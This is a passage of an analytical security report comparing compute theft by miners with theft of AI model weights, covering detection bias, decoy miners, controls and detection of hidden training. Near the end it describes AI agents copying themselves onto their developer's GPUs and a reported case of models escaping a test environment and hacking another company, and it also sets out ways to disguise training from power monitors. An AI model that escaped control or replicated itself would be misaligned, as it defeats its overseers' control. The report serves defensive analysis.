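The report shows that Mandiant's cases are very different from ordinary break-ins on Google's cloud. Intruders got in through software flaws in 2 percent of Mandiant's cases, but in 44.5 percent of the incidents on Google's own cloud over the same six months. In several of the Google cloud incidents, intruders installed the mining program XMRig within about 48 hours of the announcement of a flaw in React, software for building websites. The report doesn't count the intruders' goals in the Google cloud incidents, so nobody outside Google can tell whether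 mining is still the most common one.

The 2021 figure, 43 of 50 machines, has weaknesses too. Even if the sample were random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 74 to 93 percent. The sample was not random, because Google could only examine hacked machines that it knew about. All of these figures describe ordinary cloud accounts, and nobody has published a similar count for supercomputers or AI clusters.

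### Detection bias

The larger problem is detection bias, meaning that people find some kinds of intrusion more often than others. Suppose that of 100 intrusions, 60 are by people who want to mine and 40 are by people who want data. If operators discover 80 percent of the mining cases and 20 percent of the data cases, they know of 48 miners and 8 data thieves. Miners then make up 48 of the 56 known cases, or 86 percent, although they were only 60 percent of the intruders.

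The general formula is

K = m × a / (m × a + (1 − m) × b)

where K is the share of known cases that are mining, m is the true share, a is the fraction of mining cases that operators discover and b is the fraction of data cases. Anyone who knows K can work backwards, and only the ratio of a to b matters. There are six known miners for every known data thief in the example. If operators discover mining four times as often as data theft, the true ratio is 6 / 4, or three miners to two data thieves. If they discover it six times as often, the two groups are equally large. At ten times, data thieves outnumber miners by five to three.

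Google's 2021 figure is also 86 percent. The example shows that a figure of this size could arise even if 40 percent of intruders wanted data. It doesn't show that the true share was 60 percent, because nobody knows the detection rates behind Google's figure.

Operators probably discover mining more often than data theft. A miner loads the processors and contacts its pool for as long as it earns money, while someone copying files needs to be active only briefly and leaves the originals in place. Google Cloud describes an espionage group linked to Iran that had access to one victim for more than two years and copied nearly a terabyte of data. It also describes intruders linked to China who went unnoticed for at least 18 months while taking source code. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant draws the same contrast between criminals who want immediate results and spies who want to stay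 as long as possible.

However, a break-in that took two years to discover still enters the statistics eventually. Break-ins stay out of the statistics permanently when the intruder deleted the logs or left before anyone noticed.

Some kinds of data theft are also very easy to discover, because an extortionist has to tell the victim. Many countries require organisations to report thefts of personal data, while a university that finds a miner can often delete it and tell no one. Mining is probably overrepresented among the incidents that cluster operators notice, and data theft among those that companies report publicly or hire investigators for. The size of either effect on AI clusters is unknown.

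### When the miner was not the whole story

Investigators who find a miner can misunderstand why the attacker broke in, because the miner looks like a complete explanation. At least one espionage group seems to have counted on this.

Microsoft reported in 2020 that a group it calls BISMUTH, which has spied on companies, governments and human rights organisations since at least 2012, had begun installing Monero miners. In July and August, the group attacked private companies and government institutions in France and Vietnam. Each attack began with an email written for one person at the organisation, and the attackers sometimes exchanged several messages with that person before the attachment was opened. The group then spent about a month exploring the network, copied credentials and identified servers by name, including some that appeared to hold databases and files.

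The miners ran under a name resembling that of a common virtual-machine program. After installing them, the group put much of its effort into stealing more passwords, and kept spreading to new machines while the victims tried to remove it.

According to Microsoft, the group used the miners to make some extra money and to distract defenders, who treat an alert about a miner as a low priority. Distraction seems to have been by far the more important reason, because the miners earned a little over $1,000 in total, which is very little for weeks of skilled work on individually chosen victims. Microsoft could not say with high confidence what the group wanted in these attacks, but it recognised the group from its custom malware and knew its history. An investigator who found only the miner would have had no reason to suspect a spy.

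The case also weakens one argument against camouflage in the European break-ins of 2020, which is that the miners EGI described were hidden. BISMUTH disguised its miners too, and a hidden miner can still serve as a decoy if defenders find it first and are satisfied with it. There is still no evidence, though, for Davenport's suspicion of camouflage at Bath.

In a November 2022 alert, CISA and the FBI described a similar combination. They reported that intruders backed by the Iranian government had broken into a US federal civilian agency's network through Log4Shell, a widely publicised flaw in logging software. The intruders installed the XMRig miner, moved to the server that manages the agency's logins, stole credentials and set up hidden connections so they could return. The miner's purpose is less clear than in BISMUTH's case. It may have been a cover, or the hackers may have wanted some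 extra income for themselves. Either way, deleting only XMRig would have left the intruders with the stolen credentials.

Researchers once dismissed the StripedFly malware as an ordinary Monero miner. It had been spreading since at least 2017 and had infected more than a million computers by the time the security company Kaspersky published an analysis of it in 2023. The miner was one part of a much larger program that could also collect passwords, take screenshots and record sound through a microphone. Kaspersky thought the miner had helped the rest of the program escape attention for years, but could not establish what its creators wanted. Any count made before 2023 would have listed these infections as mining.

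### Intruders with several ways to make money

Most intruders who mine and also steal passwords are probably not spies. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found that malware from Mimo, a gang known for mining, collects SSH logins and tries common usernames on neighbouring machines, including the default username on many of Amazon's servers. We would expect this from someone who only wants to mine, because more logins give access to more processors.

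Other criminals will also pay for the same logins. TRIPLESTRENGTH, the gang in Google's 2025 report, mined on hijacked cloud accounts, advertised access to servers on six cloud platforms and took part in ransomware attacks. According to Google Cloud, it got at least some of its logins from records collected by password-stealing malware, and its mining software could run on ordinary processors or GPUs.

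TRIPLESTRENGTH seems to have kept its ransomware and mining separate. Google saw the ransomware only on machines in victims' own buildings, and the mining on cloud accounts. So the gang's motive on a given machine depended on what the machine was good for. A victim could not have predicted what the gang would do just from knowing who had broken in, and a victim who found the gang's miner could not have ruled out that the login was already for sale.

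Intruders can also use stolen computing time to run AI. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China were running AI on their victims' cloud machines, which gave them computing power and reduced outside monitoring. An AI company can see what customers ask a hosted model to do and can close their accounts, but it cannot see what a model is asked to do on a hijacked server. These hackers wanted computing time for something other than mining, and they may well have wanted the victims' data too. As AI becomes more useful to spies, heavy use of a stolen GPU will be weaker evidence that the intruder is an ordinary criminal.

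### Clusters without a miner

Kobalos, malware that ESET described in 2021, infected research clusters, but there was no sign of mining. ESET also found it on other servers, including those of a large internet provider in Asia. Its operators could read files, run commands and pass connections from one infected machine to another, and they also stole SSH logins.

Research clusters are attractive for mining, and these intruders already controlled the machines, so the lack of a miner suggests that they wanted something else. ESET could not tell what they wanted, but it may have been research data, or access that they could use later or sell. The intruders could also have deleted a miner, but they took so much trouble to stay hidden that they would have had little reason to run one.

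Kobalos is relevant to the common reading because it involved the same kind of target as the 2020 wave and also the theft of researchers' logins. Some intruders clearly wanted research clusters for something other than cryptocurrency. The break-in at Fugaku in November 2026 may turn out to be another example.

### Why most miners are probably just miners

BISMUTH and StripedFly are unusual, and a miner does not always indicate espionage. Most of the mining that security teams describe is crude and automatic. Mechler and Rosenblatt (2021) note in *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users* that in the cases Google examined in 2021, intruders sometimes downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in. That is too fast for a person to look through a victim's files and decide that they are worthless, so a script must have installed the miner without checking what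 else was there.

Intruders broke into some machines within half an hour of their going online, according to ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*. Google's analysts concluded that the intruders had scanned the company's whole range of internet addresses and had not chosen particular customers. They based this partly on the mining itself, so it would be slightly circular to use the mining as evidence that the intruders did not care whose machine it was. The speed of the break-ins independently supports the same conclusion, since a machine that is half an hour old rarely contains anything worth targeting.

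The way these gangs choose machines also suggests that they want processors. ShadowRay 2.0's programs checked how many processors a machine had, but not what kind of organization owned it. TRIPLESTRENGTH is an even clearer case because it used hijacked accounts to start new machines for mining, and a new machine has nothing to steal except its computing time. It later added its own accounts as billing contacts so it could start large machines at the victim's expense.

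Gangs also go to some trouble to remove each other's miners, which makes sense only if they care about the income. A miner is also a risky disguise for a spy, because it uses power, contacts a suspicious server and may prompt the operator to reinstall the whole machine, so an intruder nobody has noticed is usually better off without one.

The weak point in this argument is that automatic mining shows only what the gang did first. The gang may later have searched the system for data, or sold the login to a buyer who did.

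### What would settle a particular case?

How much a miner reveals about an intruder's motive depends on who was likely to break in. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that everyone who wants coins installs a miner and that one data thief in twenty does so as a cover or a sideline. If 200 people break into ordinary cloud servers, 120 for coins and 80 for data, investigators who catch them all will find 124 miners, 4 of them (3 percent) installed by data thieves. If 200 people break into a laboratory with valuable model weights, 20 for coins and 180 for data, investigators will find 29 miners, 9 of them (31 percent) installed by data thieves. A miner is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that an intruder on the cloud servers wanted coins, but it leaves a lot of doubt at the laboratory.

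Some other evidence barely helps to identify an attacker's motive. Miners, spies and people who sell access can all use stolen logins, and all three may hide files or delete logs because they want to keep their access. The country an intruder connects from is often just the location of the last machine they hijacked.

The order and timing of events are better evidence of motive than the miner itself. A miner that appears seconds or minutes after the break-in was probably installed automatically. One that appears after weeks of manual exploration, as in BISMUTH's attacks, needs another explanation, because the intruder gave up weeks of income by waiting. The method of entry can also indicate whether the intruder chose the victim. Exploiting a flaw present on thousands of servers suggests the intruder found the victim by scanning, while an email written for one employee suggests a deliberate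 choice.

Investigators can also look at where the intruder went next. An intruder who wants coins has reason to spread to compute nodes and start new cloud machines, while one who wants data has reason to visit file servers, mailboxes, databases or the storage that holds model weights. If the intruder used stolen logins only to start more miners, that is decent evidence that they wanted only coins. The intruders in the LiteLLM break-in of 2026 clearly wanted more than that, because they used a stolen password to copy more keys from a database.

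Network records from outside the hijacked machines could show whether a large amount of data left. Mining produces very little traffic, so a transfer of many gigabytes to an unknown server would not come from the miner. Finding no such transfer is less conclusive, because stolen passwords and small files leave hardly any trace.

The miner's income, if known, can help show what the attacker wanted. A few dollars a day is normal for a script that runs on thousands of machines, but it is a strange reward for someone who spent a month inside one organisation. Monero and private pools often hide the income, but in BISMUTH's case it was known and was one of the best clues.

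Finally, the intruder's response to losing the miner may indicate the motive. A mining gang will usually try to install it again, as ShadowRay 2.0's scripts did every 15 minutes. An intruder who ignores the loss and continues to collect passwords probably did not break in to mine cryptocurrency. The operators and police may hold much of this evidence for the European break-ins of 2020, but they have published almost none of it.

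## What follows for the security of AI computing clusters?

Operators of AI clusters have limited money and staff for security, so they have to decide which theft to guard against first. One view is that compute theft should come first, because it is what intruders and employees are known to have done most often. The opposing view is that theft of model weights should come first, because the loss would be far larger and irreversible.

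### Many small losses or one large one

The known cases support giving mining priority over the theft of model weights. PoeLLM alone infected more than 3,400 servers in 2026, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The American research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The news stories it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both models seem to have leaked through people who already had permission to use them, so neither case contradicts the 2026 report's finding.

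A lack of public cases is weak evidence that model weights are safe, since copying files is harder to notice than mining. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states that they knew of had never become public.

The size of the losses is a reason to put protecting model weights ahead of preventing mining. The largest known loss in a mining case is the $3.5 million of cloud computing that Charles Parks did not pay for. RAND gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If a mining incident costs an owner $500,000 and a theft of weights costs $200 million, one theft does as much damage as 400 mining incidents. The operator should then worry more about weights unless it expects more than 400 mining incidents for each theft.

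Training cost is only a rough guide to the loss from stolen model weights. The developer still has a copy, and any model loses value as better ones appear, so the loss could be lower. It could also be much higher, because thieves could remove the model's safeguards and pass it on, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns. Much of that harm would fall on the public, whereas the owner of a cluster bears most of the cost of mining. A company that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on protecting weights.

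None of this matters to owners whose machines hold no weights worth stealing. Many of PoeLLM's victims were running AI software such as Ollama, which people mostly use for models that anyone can download. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a public model. Most university clusters hold no secret model either, though they may hold other sensitive data. It makes sense for these owners to worry about mining before weight theft.

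At a company that has valuable weights, the two aims overlap considerably. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including outdated software, exposed logins and wrongly configured systems, all of which miners have used. The list also includes bribery, tampered equipment and flaws that the software's makers do not know about. Mining gangs rarely need those, so a cluster that keeps every miner out could still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service. If a miner does get in, the operator knows that a stranger could run programs on the cluster. Before deleting the mining software, the operator should find out whether anyone copied the weights.

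### Copying takes hours

The time needed to copy a file is

T = 8 × S / r

where T is the time in seconds, S is the size of the file in bytes and r is the speed of the connection in bits per second. In 2024 RAND assumed that the weights of leading models took up terabytes. One terabyte leaves over a connection of one gigabit a second in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table compares this with what a supercomputer with 100,000 cores would earn from Monero in the same time, at $1,725 a day.

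| Speed of outgoing connection | Time to copy one terabyte | Mining income in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | $16 |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | $160 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | $1,600 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | $16,000 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | $160,000 |

A thief would have to mine on that supercomputer for 58 days to earn $100,000. An operator who found every miner within three days would limit the thief to about $5,000. Detection that fast works well against mining, but it would not protect model weights, because a thief could copy out 32 terabytes over a gigabit connection in three days.

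Stealing a model's weights usually takes longer than copying them, because the thief must first find them and gain read access. Detecting the break-in early can therefore still prevent the theft. But a thief who wants weights has no reason to run a cryptocurrency miner, so tools that look for heavy processor use would not detect the search.

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that model weights are unusually easy to defend because of their size. Nobody can memorise a terabyte or pass it on in conversation, and it is hard to move that much data secretly. But size is a defence against secret transfers only if somebody limits or watches outgoing traffic. Smaller models are also valuable, and one with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, could be copied out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under 20 minutes.

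For clusters that need protection from capable states, and only for those, RAND recommends hardware that caps how fast data can leave the place where weights are stored. Text takes up little data, so such a cap need not get in the way of customers. A service that produced a million tokens (pieces of words) a second, at about four bytes each, would send out only 32 megabits a second. If the cap were set at that rate, a thief who used all of it could copy a terabyte in about three days, but would crowd out the customers' answers. Using only 5 percent of the cap, the thief would need almost two months. A service that makes video would need a much higher cap, which would protect its weights less.

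The same cap would do almost nothing to stop mining. The Monero miner that Shi and colleagues recorded would have used only about 8 kilobits a second even if every packet had been full-sized, so a cap of one megabit a second would leave room for more than a hundred such connections.

### Which controls stop which theft

| Control | Stops mining? | Stops weight theft? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
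| Login to submit jobs | Often | Often | Intruders can steal logins |
| Outgoing connections only to approved addresses | Often | Often | Intruders can use approved services |
| Every job tied to a named person | Often | Sometimes | Administrators can run programs without a job record |
| Quotas and usage accounting | Limits it | Hardly | Copying needs little processor time |
| Cap on the amount of data leaving | Hardly | Slows it | Small models still get out |
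| Encrypted weights | No | Often | A running model needs its weights decrypted |
| Few people with access to weights | No | Often | Those few can still steal them |

An operator with little money should begin with the measures in the first three rows, which help against both kinds of theft. For Ray users, Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend firewall rules, a proxy server that checks who submits a job, and a free tool from Anyscale that looks for exposed connections. These cost very little compared with the clusters. At normal cloud prices, one of the clusters hijacked in ShadowRay 2.0 would have cost over $3 million a year.

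NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft set of adjustments to the US government's general security rules, recommends a second login factor for supercomputers. It also limits ordinary users to the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned them. After logging in, however, users may move between nodes without giving the second factor again. This is convenient for researchers, but it also means that an intruder who has taken over a user's session can move between nodes without the second factor.

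Restricting outgoing connections is difficult. AI developers use GitHub every day, but an operator who approved all of it would have let the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers' instructions through. Keeping checked copies of the necessary software inside the cluster would be safer, but somebody would have to maintain them.

Quotas limit the damage from a stolen account, and usage accounting can show which project is using more than its share. Neither helps much against someone copying files, who could finish within an ordinary user's allowance.

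Encryption protects model weights in storage, but processors normally need them in readable form to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts data only inside a protected part of the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that even the data centre's operator cannot then read it. This protection conflicts with detecting mining, because an operator who cannot look inside a customer's job cannot easily see that an intruder is mining with the customer's account. The operator could still get some warning from power use and network traffic.

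Limits on outgoing data also do not protect a third kind of valuable information, the methods developers use to build better models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these methods. An employee can pass on some of them in a brief conversation, and an intruder can read them off a screen.

### Stolen GPUs as a danger in themselves

Mining costs the owner money but does little other harm. An intruder with access to AI GPUs could do something worse with them, such as secretly training a model. The number of operations in a training run is

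C = n × u × p × t

where n is the number of GPUs, u is the fraction of their top speed that the run achieves, p is the top speed of one GPU in operations per second, and t is the time in seconds. An H100 can make about 10^15 operations a second. A thousand of them running at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days would make 1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 2,592,000, or about 10^24 operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This run would reach a tenth of that threshold. It would use about three times as much computing as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020, but far less than the leading models of 2026. Ten thousand H100s would reach the threshold in about a month, and the original thousand would reach it in about 290 days.

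A thief who only wanted money would probably use stolen GPUs to mine cryptocurrency rather than to train a model in secret. Mining Pearl on a thousand H100s for 30 days would bring in about $1.1 million at the June price. Renting them for the same period would cost about $1.5 million at MiningBoard's July price of $2.12 an hour each. Secret training makes more sense for someone who cannot rent GPUs, perhaps because of sanctions, or who does not want a cloud provider to know about the model.

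The thief would also have to get the training data in and the finished model out. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, and uses the GPUs best at about 20 tokens per parameter. For 10^24 operations, this gives a model with about 90 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 7 terabytes of text. The finished model would be about 180 gigabytes. A cap on outgoing data would slow this thief too, but without one the thief could copy the model out over a gigabit connection in 24 minutes.

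A month of hidden training might be detectable from the data centre's total power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that recognises training by the rhythm of its repeated steps. In simulations where the operator claimed to be running only finished models, the method caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It needs only two power readings a second.

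Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways to hide the training. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a day the method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result, which would stretch the thief's 30 days to between 58 and 110.

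These results concern an operator hiding training from an inspector. A thief hiding from the operator has some advantages. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts, less than 1 percent of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre. If the owner also trains models there, the rhythm of training is no reason for suspicion. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would also be unable to distinguish permitted training from unauthorised training.

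On such a cluster, staff are more likely to notice that GPUs are missing. The run would take 720,000 GPU-hours, which an outsider would struggle to hide from anyone comparing usage with the approved projects. An employee who could record the run under a real project might be able to hide it, as long as nobody asked to see the results.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that US companies notify the government of their largest training runs, partly to prevent an undetected and unauthorised one, but a company cannot report a run it does not know about. A later step, giving auditors of the largest data centres detailed usage reports, would be more useful against a thief. But the reports would be anonymous, so an auditor who saw a suspicious job would need the data centre owner's help to find out whose it was.

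Running an existing model takes far fewer GPUs than training a new one. A single server with eight GPUs can run many of the models that anyone can download, and an operator could easily overlook eight GPUs in a cluster of thousands. Hackers linked to China have already run AI on their victims' cloud machines. Secretly running a model on someone else's cluster seems a more likely danger than secretly training one, and a threshold for training would not apply to it.

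The thief could also be an AI agent, as ROME's mining suggests. If an agent started an extra copy of itself on its developer's own GPUs, it would not need to send any weights out, so a cap on outgoing data would not stop it. Quotas and job records might. In a more serious incident since then, OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written mainly for labs close to automating their own research, counts models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as insider threats, but its current version has no measures specifically against them.

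### Does security guidance mention compute theft?

General guidance on computer security covers the theft of computing power. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496.001 Compute Hijacking*, an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, describes how attackers use hijacked machines for heavy computing and lists cryptocurrency mining as a common purpose. NIST's 2024 guide for supercomputers includes one sentence warning that login nodes are "susceptible to computational resource abuse".

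NIST's 2025 draft overlay is less direct. It discusses overloaded login nodes as a denial-of-service problem, which an attacker or a user's mistake may cause. It also gives compute nodes and data storage the lowest priority for logging, although miners run on compute nodes and model weights are kept in storage. The ranking has a rationale, since logging everything can slow a large cluster and the management servers can control all the other machines. But an operator who followed the advice without adding other monitoring would have the fewest records from the places where computing time and weights are stolen. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), tailors 60 security controls to supercomputers and names the protection of AI models among its purposes.

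Security guidance for AI clusters concentrates on protecting model weights and data. RAND deliberately limited its 2024 report to the theft of weights. Guo and Tomlinson's analysis has 14 headings for threats and challenges, including model theft and insiders, but none for mining or other compute theft. They come closest when they warn that customers who share hardware may compete for it, and that attackers may flood a model with requests that use a lot of compute. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) names capable states and sophisticated insiders as the attackers to prepare for. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists availability as an objective alongside secrecy and integrity, and compute theft could fall under availability.

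The labs' own commitments have a similar emphasis. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the policies of companies including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. One common element is model weight security, which METR defines as measures to keep unauthorised people from accessing the weights. Illicit mining on a lab's cluster would not breach such a commitment if the miner never accessed the weights. No leading lab seems to have made a separate public commitment about stolen computing time.

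For mining, this gap probably does little harm, because a lab that can protect its weights from criminals should also be able to keep most miners out. The gap matters more for the secret use of GPUs. A lab could meet its commitments on weights without checking who used each GPU-hour, so an employee or agent running an unapproved model might go unnoticed.

### Do open clusters reveal anything about closed ones?

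Much of the evidence on compute theft comes from university clusters and badly protected cloud servers, which are very different from a leading lab's training cluster. NIST notes in its draft overlay that a list of permitted software may be impractical on a supercomputer, and that large data flows in and out can overwhelm ordinary monitoring tools. According to NIST's 2024 guide, the machines that transfer data often lack a normal firewall because it would slow them down. A lab with a few hundred users doing similar work can be much stricter. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in GPU memory, also notes that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under tighter control.

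Break-ins at universities are probably a poor guide to how often outsiders break into closed clusters. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates the leading labs at roughly the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders but not states. If that is right, mining gangs should seldom get in, and finding a miner on a lab's training cluster would be much more alarming than finding one on a university cluster.

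But the two kinds of cluster have a lot in common. Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into the same four parts as a supercomputer, for access, management, computing and storage, and note that many AI clusters use the scheduler Slurm. They consider the internet-facing part more exposed in an AI data centre, because it also handles customers' requests to the models and fetches outside data. *CloakLM* adds that finished models often run on rented GPUs in shared data centres, so the weights have to be there too. A company with a closed training cluster can therefore still have copies of its best model in less protected places.

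The objection is weakest for insiders, since a closed cluster still has staff, and employees mined even at Sarov. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. An employee with legitimate access to thousands of GPUs needs far less sophistication to misuse some of them.

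Contractors are a risk as well. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached the model Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, reportedly on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The breach involved unauthorised use of a model, so it was closer to LLMjacking than to the theft of weights that the labs' commitments mainly address.
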